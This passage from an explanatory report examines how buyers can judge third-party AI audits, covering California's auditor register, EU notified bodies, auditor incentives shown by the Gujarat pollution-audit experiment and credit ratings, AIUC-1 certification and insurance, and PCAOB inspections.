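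The government therefore favoured professionalisation. People earn professional certification by developing and demonstrating expertise, perhaps by taking a course. To be registered, they have their existing skills and experience assessed against professional standards by a regulated authority. The government suggested starting with auditors, whose work is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance, but thought it was too early to set up a regulated body. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards of competence for cybersecurity staff.

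Support for this route is broad, though much of it comes from organisations that would run or benefit from it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists BSI and UKAS among the founding members of the consortium that is developing the profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that does not sell certificates, is also a member. It had already examined how to professionalise the field in *Going pro?* (2025), which makes seven recommendations to policymakers.

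The consortium's initial term ends in mid-2027. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that work was under way, but that the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The roadmap had noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance, a gap that has since narrowed. PECB (2026), a training and certification company, announced that UKAS had accredited it on 18 August to certify individuals who audit or implement 42001 management systems. A retailer can now check whether an auditor has an accredited personal certificate, but the certificate covers auditing a company's procedures, and a person could earn it without ever having tested a model for bias.

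Unlike process certification, professional standards could still give an auditor some reason to refuse a client who wants a finding removed, because an auditor who breaches the code of ethics could lose their registration. That depends on someone investigating complaints and striking offenders off the register, which the consortium has yet to arrange.

### California's register

California has gone furthest in regulating AI auditors by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

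An earlier version of AB 1405 would have let readers see auditors' methods. It required each auditor to file an operating procedure that described its protocols "in sufficient detail to enable a third party to assess" whether its audits followed recognised industry standards. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text alongside earlier drafts, shows that legislators removed this requirement.

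| Subject | Earlier version | Law as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating procedure | Enough detail for a third party to assess the audits | References to any standards the auditor applies |
| Claims of accuracy, reliability or validity | Documents that substantiate them | A description of the basis for them |
| Trade secrets | No provision for redacting the procedure | "Reasonable redactions" allowed |
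| Working for the auditee | Not within 12 months after the audit | No seeking or accepting a job during the audit |
| Start of registration | 2027 | 2029 |

The procedure will be public, because the agency must publish all the registration information that auditors provide. But an auditor could comply with a page that names two ISO standards, mentions internal validation and blacks out the rest as a trade secret. An auditor also has to describe the basis for a detection rate, such as 90%, only if it advertises one, so it can disclose less by making no claim. If that part of the register is blank, the retailer should ask the auditor about it.

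The law's rules on audit reports are stronger. A report must state the scope and results, include the documents needed to show the basis for those results, and describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor must keep its supporting records for ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by addressing the same subjects and following their own profession's standards. However, the report goes to the auditee, and the law does not require the auditee to share it. The retailer should ask the vendor for the full report rather than a summary.

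Many audits will fall outside the law, which covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. If the résumé vendor buys a bias test only to reassure customers, the auditor probably won't need to register. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the law as a ban on unregistered people offering or conducting AI audits, but the enacted text is narrower.

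### Whether a register does harm

A register without standards could make matters worse by lending the state's credibility to poor auditors. In the earlier example of 100 vendors, a clean report was wrong about 3% of the time if it came from the careful auditor and about 17% if it came from the careless one. Suppose both auditors register, each examines the same 100 tools, and the retailer can't tell them apart. A clean report from a registered auditor is then wrong about 10% of the time (18 of 174), but a retailer that takes registration as a sign of care will expect it to be wrong only 3% of the time.

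California law requires the register to state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement. But it also requires auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, so customers will see the number far more often than the disclaimer.

AB 1405 requires auditors to be independent, have the necessary skills and follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The last condition may exempt many auditors from following any standard, since few of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed referred to an established one. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, but the law does not provide for an entrance exam or routine inspections of auditors' work.

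The case for the register rests on complaints. An employee who sees an auditor skip its tests can report it to the state, and the auditor can't lawfully retaliate. An investigator could then review ten years of records. An unregistered market has neither this complaint process nor these records. The objection would also be much weaker if California wrote proper standards before registration begins. SB 813, the second bill that Newsom signed, starts that work by requiring the agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", according to Transparency Coalition. The group testified for both California bills and is hopeful about them. If the working groups produce only general principles by 2029, registration in California will show little more than that the state can locate the auditor.

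### Other states and Washington

Illinois started by requiring developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also sets rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study, in which a state commission on technology must recommend a licensing system for auditors. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

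Illinois's approach is risky because a legal duty to buy audits brings in customers who want the cheapest acceptable report. Virginia may avoid this problem by first defining what makes an auditor competent, but its residents have no new protection in the meantime.

Federal proposals differ over whether evaluators need approval. The VET AI Act, which Senator John Hickenlooper first introduced in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators and would set up a committee to recommend how to certify those evaluators. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would not require evaluators to have a licence. After Politico published the draft in October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill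 already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and said it would rewrite it, so the effect on California's register is unclear.

A reasonable argument against licensing evaluators now is that a licensing board would have to examine candidates on methods that experts still dispute. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge" and notes how hard it is to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to. The board might fall back on degrees, insurance and years in business, which would favor large accounting firms over small research groups. But without an approval requirement, an AI company can choose the evaluator it prefers, and Anthropic would be choosing evaluators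 under the rules it drafted. A lighter option would be to let anyone evaluate, but require each evaluator to publish its error rates or state that it has never measured them.

### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a system the EU already applied to medical devices and lifts. Each member state designates an authority, which approves certifiers called notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the companies it assesses, can't advise them, and must keep their information confidential. Certifiers applying for approval can show their competence with an accreditation certificate or other documents.

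Annex VII of the Act gives notified bodies strong powers of access. They review the company's quality management system and technical documentation, and can have full access to the training and test data where their work requires it. If a notified body isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also demand access to the model's parameters once it has exhausted other ways of checking. A 42001 audit can proceed without any of these things.

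The résumé tool would get none of this scrutiny, because the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk but lets its maker assess it internally. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need a notified body, and even their makers can often avoid one by following official standards. AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, is assessed under the existing procedure for those products. A vendor that advertises a notified body's approval of its résumé tool under the AI Act has probably misunderstood the law or is trying to mislead its customers.

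### Industrial silicone and announced visits

The medical-device system that the EU copied had already failed badly. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A French court later jailed PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, for fraud.

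TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it made. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived, and TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was a victim of the fraud.

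The Court of Justice decided that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. German courts then rejected the claim against TÜV Rheinland by the woman who had brought the case, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court found the same certifier negligent in a case over the same implants.

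TÜV Rheinland's credentials were genuine, but there were weaknesses in what its certificate covered and how it gathered evidence. AI has the same problem. The résumé vendor can show an auditor tidy documents and a compliant version of its tool on an agreed date, then run a different version for clients the next day, which is much easier than hiding drums of silicone.

The EU has since tightened its rules for medical devices. For higher-risk devices, notified bodies must now make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of the factory's output. The AI Act's Annex VII requires periodic audits and permits extra tests during them, but doesn't require surprise visits. The retailer can still ask whether the auditor has ever tested the live product without warning the vendor.

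### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies obtain security reports and certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer published an accusation against it on Substack under the name DeepDelver, citing leaked client documents. The writer alleged that Delve had given clients invented evidence and had drafted auditors' conclusions in advance, which the audit firms it worked with then signed with little or no checking. If so, clients were showing their own customers reports on audits that had barely taken place.

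Delve denied the accusation. It said that it doesn't issue reports, and that its software organises a client's information and gives auditors access to it. According to Delve, independent, licensed auditors write the final reports and opinions, and clients can choose their own auditor. The company described the supposedly invented evidence as templates that help clients document their procedures.

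An anonymous post is weak evidence by itself, even if it cites leaked documents, and templates are common in this business. Delve's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because the accusation was that independent auditors had signed conclusions they had not reached. A licence shows that an authority once found the auditor fit to practise, but not that the auditor did the work on a particular report.

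The retailer can check some of this itself. It should identify the firm that signed the report, which may not be the company whose logo is on the vendor's website, and confirm that firm's licence or accreditation with the body that issued it. It can then ask the person who signed to name one test the team ran itself and one problem it found. If the report describes its tests and findings in the same words as another company's report, the retailer should ask to see the records behind them.

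## Checking who pays the auditor and what a wrong report costs it

Even an auditor that ran every test it describes has to interpret the results, and the vendor is usually paying for the audit. The vendor also chooses the auditor, decides whether to hire it again, and may buy other services from it. These incentives can influence the auditor's conclusion even if nobody invents evidence.

### How payment changes an honest result

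Letting vendors choose their auditor can fill a market with lenient reports even if no auditor changes any results. Suppose two honest auditors each have 100 clients. One fails 20% of its clients every year and the other fails 5%, because their secret pass marks differ, and every vendor that fails moves to the other auditor. After a year the strict firm has 85 clients and the lenient one has 115. The totals stop changing at 40 and 160, when eight vendors leave each firm every year. The lenient firm then audits four in five vendors. Retailers never learn which firm is stricter, though vendors learn it from their own results.

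The hope of renewal mainly affects an auditor's judgment calls. The auditor who had to decide whether to drop ten incomplete applications could have defended either choice, but only one would have pleased the client. An auditor makes dozens of such decisions, and if most of them slightly favor the client, together they can turn a fail into a pass.

A rough formula shows when money favours accuracy. Let *R* be the profit that an auditor expects to lose by reporting bad news, *L* what it would lose if someone exposed a wrong clean report, and *q* the chance of exposure. Accuracy pays only if

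*q* × *L* > *R*

Suppose a client's future audits are worth £100,000 in profit, and an unfavourable report cuts the chance of keeping the client from 90% to 40%. Then *R* is £50,000. If exposure would cost the auditor £1 million, accuracy pays only if the chance of exposure is above 5%. Bias in a résumé tool is hard to notice, so the chance may well be below 5%, and a secret method lowers it further.

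Selling consultancy to the vendor raises *R*. If the auditor also expects £300,000 in profit from advising the vendor and would lose that work along with the audit, *R* rises to £200,000 and the chance of exposure has to be above 20%. An auditor that has advised the vendor may also have to criticise its own work. Desai, whose firm sells assessments, writes that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it is examining.

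Preparing a client for an audit can be hard to distinguish from advising it. Sensiba, an American accounting firm that audits AI agents, tells prospective clients that the practical first step is a "gap assessment" against the standard, and directs them to its own services page. A gap assessment that only lists what is missing is much like an early audit. But if the same firm then designs the missing controls, it will later be auditing its own work.

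The best large-scale evidence of how these pressures affect audits comes from factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to international companies, all by one auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and when a member of the team had audited the same factory before. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

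The study couldn't compare these reports with the true number of violations. Buyers may let the suppliers they trust most arrange their own audits, in which case some of the difference would reflect fewer violations at those factories. But it is hard to explain every pattern that way. The auditors worked for the same company, so a reader who had its written procedures would still not have known which teams were likely to miss violations. A retailer can use these results by asking who did the work on the résumé tool, what training they had, and how many times they had audited this vendor.

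### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest test of making auditors independent of the companies they audit took place in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for half of the eligible factories in two industrial regions, then measured the pollution themselves.

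Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor visited in three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The safeguards were good on paper. Each team of four needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certification for filing a false report.

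Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories in the usual system reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen 233 of them, the researchers changed four things:

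1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced, and typically came about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

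The other 240 factories still chose and paid their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of these factories, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| Late in the second year | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
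| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

If the back-checks were right, at least a third of the "compliant" readings were false in the usual system (29 ÷ 85), and at least 8% were false in the reformed one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Week-to-week changes in pollution would have made some back-checks higher and others lower, and they cannot explain why almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

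Some firms worked in both systems at once, nine of them in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported more pollution at the factories where they had been assigned than at those that had hired them, although they used the same people, with the same equipment and qualifications, for both. The difference between the systems therefore wasn't simply due to better auditors moving to the reformed one.

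About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

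The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories did most of the cleaning up. They had the most reason to respond to accurate reports, because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

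### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks, because every reformed factory got all four together. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately, and they thought some parts would be useless alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could pocket the extra money. An auditor that faced back-checks but needed factories to hire it would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs, they could not afford to do the sampling.

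There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported at the reformed factories rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But every auditor in the reformed system got the bonus at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate at factories in the usual system, presumably because they now thought they could be checked there too.

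The psychologist Max Bazerman and others argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The results from Gujarat suggest that changing auditors' incentives can overcome much of this bias, but not all of it, since auditors in the reformed system still reported too many readings just under the limit.

For a client holding an AI audit done by a secret method, the most useful detail may be that the Gujarat auditors' method was not secret. The regulator fixed the format of the report, and auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures. Auditors invented readings anyway. To check them, the back-checkers only needed to return to the factory and measure again, which they could have done even if the auditors had refused to explain anything.

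The reform is harder to copy for AI audits. A second laboratory can measure sulphur dioxide in the same chimney, but two competent AI auditors may disagree about what counts as bias, and a vendor can change its software in the ten days between visits. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory, while most buyers of AI assurance can only buy elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues caution that the effect might fade after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They also suggest that complex audits may need longer assignments, because an auditor can't learn a new company's books every year.

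The experiment does give the retailer a quick check that requires no access to the method. The retailer can compare the fee with the work described. If the auditor says experts spent five minutes reading each of 5,000 résumés, it is claiming more than 400 hours of work. A fee of £8,000 would pay those experts less than £20 an hour, even if none of it went to anything else.

### Credit ratings and the published model

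A public method might expose bad judgment even if it doesn't guarantee honest measurement. Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a good test of this, because rating agencies had published much of their modelling, and the companies that sold bonds paid for the ratings.

The most troublesome ratings were for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank pooled many loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool in slices. Investors in the top slice were paid first, so it could earn the highest rating, AAA, even though some of the loans might default. An agency's model simulated defaults in the pool and calculated how large the AAA slice could safely be. The bank wanted that slice to be as large as possible, because safer slices sold for more.

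Suppose the model calculates that £68 million of a £100 million pool can be AAA, but the agency allows £76 million. An investor who has the model can reproduce the £68 million. But the rating depends on the extra £8 million, which came from somebody's judgment.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for such differences in 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency had often allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model implied. The factors that might have justified these adjustments explained them poorly, but the agency clearly tended to add more when the model allowed less. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. They also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next rating down.

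The study covers a single agency, and judgment can improve on a model that leaves something out. But if these adjustments had reflected real knowledge, the CDOs that received the largest ones should not have done worse. In earlier work that Duflo and colleagues cite, the same pair also found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and that the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

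Publishing the model therefore helped only in part. Researchers could identify the adjustments by comparing the ratings with the model, but they did so after investors had lost their money. An AI auditor that publishes its scoring formula can make the same kind of adjustment, for example by treating a failed test as an anomaly. The retailer should ask for the score that the formula gave and, separately, for every decision that changed it.

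American law now deals with some of this. Since 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required agencies to record their reasons whenever a rating for this kind of product differs materially from what the model implied. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it require agencies to publish the methodology and main assumptions behind each rating, and statistics on how their past ratings performed. Agencies must also keep sales staff out of rating decisions. If an analyst leaves to work for a company whose bonds they rated, the agency must review those ratings. The SEC examines every registered agency annually.

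The law did not change who pays. Congress told the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign agencies to new deals, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The SEC did the study but did not set up the board. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, secured a smaller reform, an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. An agency paid before it reaches a conclusion has less reason to worry about losing that fee over bad news, though it may still worry about losing the next one.

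### AIUC-1 and its several roles

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, claims that having the certifier share the losses is a better answer to the payment problem. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance.

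The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They cover dangers that older certificates leave out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, explains each party's role in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

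| Job | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Writes the standard | AIUC |
| Accredits the auditors | AIUC |
| Chooses the auditor | The vendor |
| Collects evidence and writes the report | The auditor |
| Runs the technical tests | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Sells insurance to certified vendors | AIUC |

Auditors visit once a year, and AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter. The repeated tests are an advantage over a certificate based on one test, because a vendor may change an agent's model or instructions many times in a year. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

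AIUC-1 also requires a closer examination of the product than the management certificates that many vendors hold. According to Sensiba, an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then be tested with thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave. Sensiba sells these audits, so its opinion that AIUC-1 is the most technically grounded certificate available deserves less weight than its description of the audit steps.

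AIUC's scheme requires a witness audit before an auditor receives full accreditation. Sensiba had provisional accreditation during its witness audit, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. It lists BDO, Grant Thornton and Coalfire among the other firms in the scheme. National accreditation bodies are not involved, so the auditors' accreditation is only as reliable as AIUC's judgment.

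Anyone can read the controls, but a buyer also needs to know how AIUC applied them to a particular product. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI platforms had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection. The number of tests means little by itself. An agent that failed 3 of 900 tests and one that failed 90 could both have a certificate, depending on the pass mark and on what the vendor fixed afterwards. AIUC has good reason to keep its prompts secret, but it has no good reason to withhold the number of failures.

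Vendors also have some control over scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A buyer should therefore check that the report names the agent, the model version, the tools it can use and the data it can reach. Zeltser adds that in some areas that depend on judgment, especially safety and society, a vendor can meet a requirement with documents alone.

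### The joint offering with American accountants

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Their joint offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the SOC report on controls for areas such as security and privacy. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still in a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

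The two halves complement each other, because a SOC 2 report may not cover how a company's agent behaves. Accountants also follow rules that AIUC-1 lacked. Their code of conduct restricts their financial ties to a client whose controls they examine, and bars them from taking a fee that depends on the result.

Those rules bind the accounting firm but don't separate AIUC's roles as author of the standard, tester and seller of insurance. The vendor also still chooses the auditor, and Zeltser warns that competition for repeat business, with promises of "fast and easy" audits, has already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. A retailer that receives one of the joint reports in 2027 should find out which tests the accountant ran and which it took from AIUC.

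### Whether an insurer has reason to test well

AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The argument is good but limited. In the earlier example of 100 vendors, the careful auditor passed 78 tools, of which 2 were biased, and the careless one passed 96, of which 16 were biased. Suppose each auditor also charges £10,000 a year to insure each tool it passes, and a biased tool has a 10% chance each year of causing a £1 million claim. Each auditor's expected profit or loss, before testing costs, depends on who pays the claims.

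| Who pays the claims | Careful tester | Careless tester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tester pays them all | £580,000 profit | £640,000 loss |
| Nobody, because the policy excludes bias | £780,000 profit | £960,000 profit |
| Another insurer, which gives the tester a 20% commission on premiums | £156,000 profit | £192,000 profit |

The insurer in the first row loses money if it audits carelessly, whereas an auditor that lives on fees does better by being careless than by being careful. An insurer also keeps records of claims, which it could eventually use to learn which tests predict trouble, while few auditors learn what happened to the systems they passed.

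In the second row, much depends on the policy's exclusions, because an insurer has a financial reason to look for the faults it covers. If its policy pays for stolen data but not for discrimination, it may test much more carefully for data leaks than for bias, yet a certificate for both will look equally reliable on each. A cap on claims also limits the insurer's incentive. If the cap is £1 million, the insurer loses no more from a fault that does £20 million of damage than from one that does £1 million.

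In the third row, the tester arranges cover that a larger insurer provides, as insurance start-ups often do. The insurer would eventually notice the claims and might end the arrangement, which would hurt the tester, but until then the tester would earn more by being lenient. The founders' argument is therefore strongest if AIUC bears a substantial share of the losses itself. A buyer should ask which company pays claims on AIUC's policies and how much of each loss falls on AIUC. It should also ask whether this vendor bought a policy at all, because AIUC faces no claims from a vendor it certified but did not insure.

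Large, rare losses weaken the incentive even when the insurer is liable for the whole loss. Many agents run on the same few underlying models, so one flaw could cause trouble for hundreds of policyholders in the same week. If the chance of such an event is 2% a year, there is a 90% chance of five years without one. During that time a careless insurer would look just as sound as a careful one and could charge less. When the loss came, it might exceed everything the insurer owned, and the insurer would not bear the excess.

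Zeltser also reports a broader objection from Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC fails a vendor, it loses a customer for both the certificate and the insurance. If its tests are too hard, it can rewrite the standard. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008. The comparison is slightly unfair because the rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated, but it holds for any vendor that buys the certificate without the insurance.

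If a certified agent fails, the vendor's customer usually bears the loss first. Suppose a retailer's agent wrongly refunds £300,000. The retailer can claim from the vendor if their contract allows it, and the vendor can claim from its insurer if the policy covers the loss. The certificate alone doesn't entitle the retailer to compensation. Before relying on the insurance, the retailer should read the policy's exclusions and limit, and check whether other customers' claims count against the same limit.

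### Terms to ask for

A retailer can ask for terms that make an auditor lose less by reporting honestly or lose more by issuing a wrong report, even though it can't redesign the market for audits.

| Term | What to ask for | Why it may not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee disclosure | The audit fee, all other income from the vendor in the past three years, and the vendor's share of the auditor's revenue | It reveals the conflict without removing it |
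| No consultancy | A statement that the auditor did not design, build or advise on anything it examined | The auditor may hope to sell advice later |
| Rotation | A new lead auditor every few years, and the number of years that the current one has served | The vendor can replace one lenient auditor with another |
| Outside appointment | Someone other than the vendor chooses the auditor and sets the fee | Whoever appoints the auditor may also want a cheap or favourable report |
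| Liability | A written promise that the retailer can rely on the report, with a meaningful limit | The auditor may be unable to pay, or may weaken its conclusions |

Fee disclosure is the easiest to get and can show how much an auditor depends on the vendor. If the vendor provides 2% of the auditor's revenue, the auditor can afford to lose it. If the vendor provides 40%, losing its business over a critical report might force the auditor to lay off staff. Unpaid auditors can also face pressure. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to come back.

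The evidence for rotation is mixed. Short, Toffel and Hugill's finding about repeat visits suggests that new auditors notice more. American law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to change after five years, and EU law generally requires public companies to change audit firms after ten. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still widely reported falsely because each new auditor also needed the factory's business. Rotation creates a further problem when methods are secret, since two firms' scores may not be comparable and a tool could seem to improve when only the test has changed.

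Having an outside party appoint the auditor addresses the cause of the problem, but it is the hardest remedy to arrange. No single retailer wants to pay for an audit that benefits a vendor's other 39 clients. But the clients could split the cost, choose an auditor by lot from a list they all accept, and pay to have some of its tests repeated. An insurer or regulator could do the same. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

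### Liability to the people who rely on the report

A retailer that loses money because of a wrong report often can't sue the auditor for carelessness, because its contract is with the vendor. Courts have taken the same position on accountants. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a firm's audit of a borrower. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords decided that a company's auditors owed no general duty of care to investors who used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. Judges feared that one mistake could otherwise expose an auditor to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. This limit doesn't apply to claims for fraud, and an auditor may owe a duty to a particular person if it knew that person would rely on its work.

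The retailer can therefore try to negotiate a reliance letter, in which the auditor accepts responsibility to a named reader, usually up to a stated limit. The limit matters as much as the letter. If the auditor's liability stops at its £40,000 fee, a court case would add little to the cost of a wrong report, and the auditor in the earlier example would still have had £50,000 to lose by reporting bad news. The retailer should also ask whether the auditor has professional insurance that covers AI work.

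Too much liability can make auditors withdraw. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to greater liability when issuers quoted their ratings in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them. Some securities could not be sold without a rating in the documents, and within days the SEC's staff let issuers leave the ratings out. An AI auditor that faces unlimited claims might likewise refuse to let customers see its reports, or hedge them so heavily that they are useless. It is more realistic to ask the auditor to accept liability of up to several times its fee, to a short list of named customers. An auditor that advertises its certificate as a reason to trust a product, but accepts no responsibility to people who rely on it, shows little confidence in its own conclusion.

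## Having a confidential method inspected by someone else

An auditor that won't publish its method can still show it to an outsider who promises to keep it confidential. The outsider reads the method and the auditor's working papers, the internal record of what it did and how it reached its conclusion, and then reports on the quality of the work. This gives clients an independent assessment without revealing anything rivals could copy. American accounting firms have been inspected this way for more than 20 years. Some makers of software that analyses crime-scene DNA resisted such inspection, arguing that their test results were proof enough.

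### How inspectors read an accountant's files

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body, in 2002 after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed one another. The PCAOB now inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the process:

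1. Inspectors choose some of the firm's completed audits, and the parts of each audit they will examine. The firm can't limit or influence the choice.
2. They read the working papers for those parts and interview the people who did the work.
3. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and look at any further records. If they still suspect one, they send a written comment, which the firm can answer.
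4. The PCAOB decides which deficiencies to include in its report. The most serious category is for audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

Aobdia reports in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* that inspectors spend about a week on each audit and are all experienced former auditors.

For the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits and judged that three lacked enough evidence. In one, Deloitte had tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue because it relied on the client's controls without testing any that covered the accuracy of prices. Nobody could have discovered this from Deloitte's published opinion. Similarly, a retailer with a ten-page report on a résumé tool couldn't tell from the report if the auditor had tested too few résumés.

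Much of the inspection process stays private. The PCAOB refers to clients by letters, such as "Issuer A", and doesn't publish the working papers. By law it must withhold criticisms of a firm's quality control for 12 months, and it publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published withheld parts of two earlier reports for this reason. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix the problems. But clients may rely on a firm for a year without knowing that the PCAOB found serious weaknesses, and they may never find out.

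Inspectors also see only the records the auditor kept and what the client has made public. Without direct access to the client's books, they can usually tell that an opinion lacked support but not that it was wrong. The PCAOB placed none of the three deficient Deloitte audits in its category for incorrect opinions.

### What the deficiency rates mean

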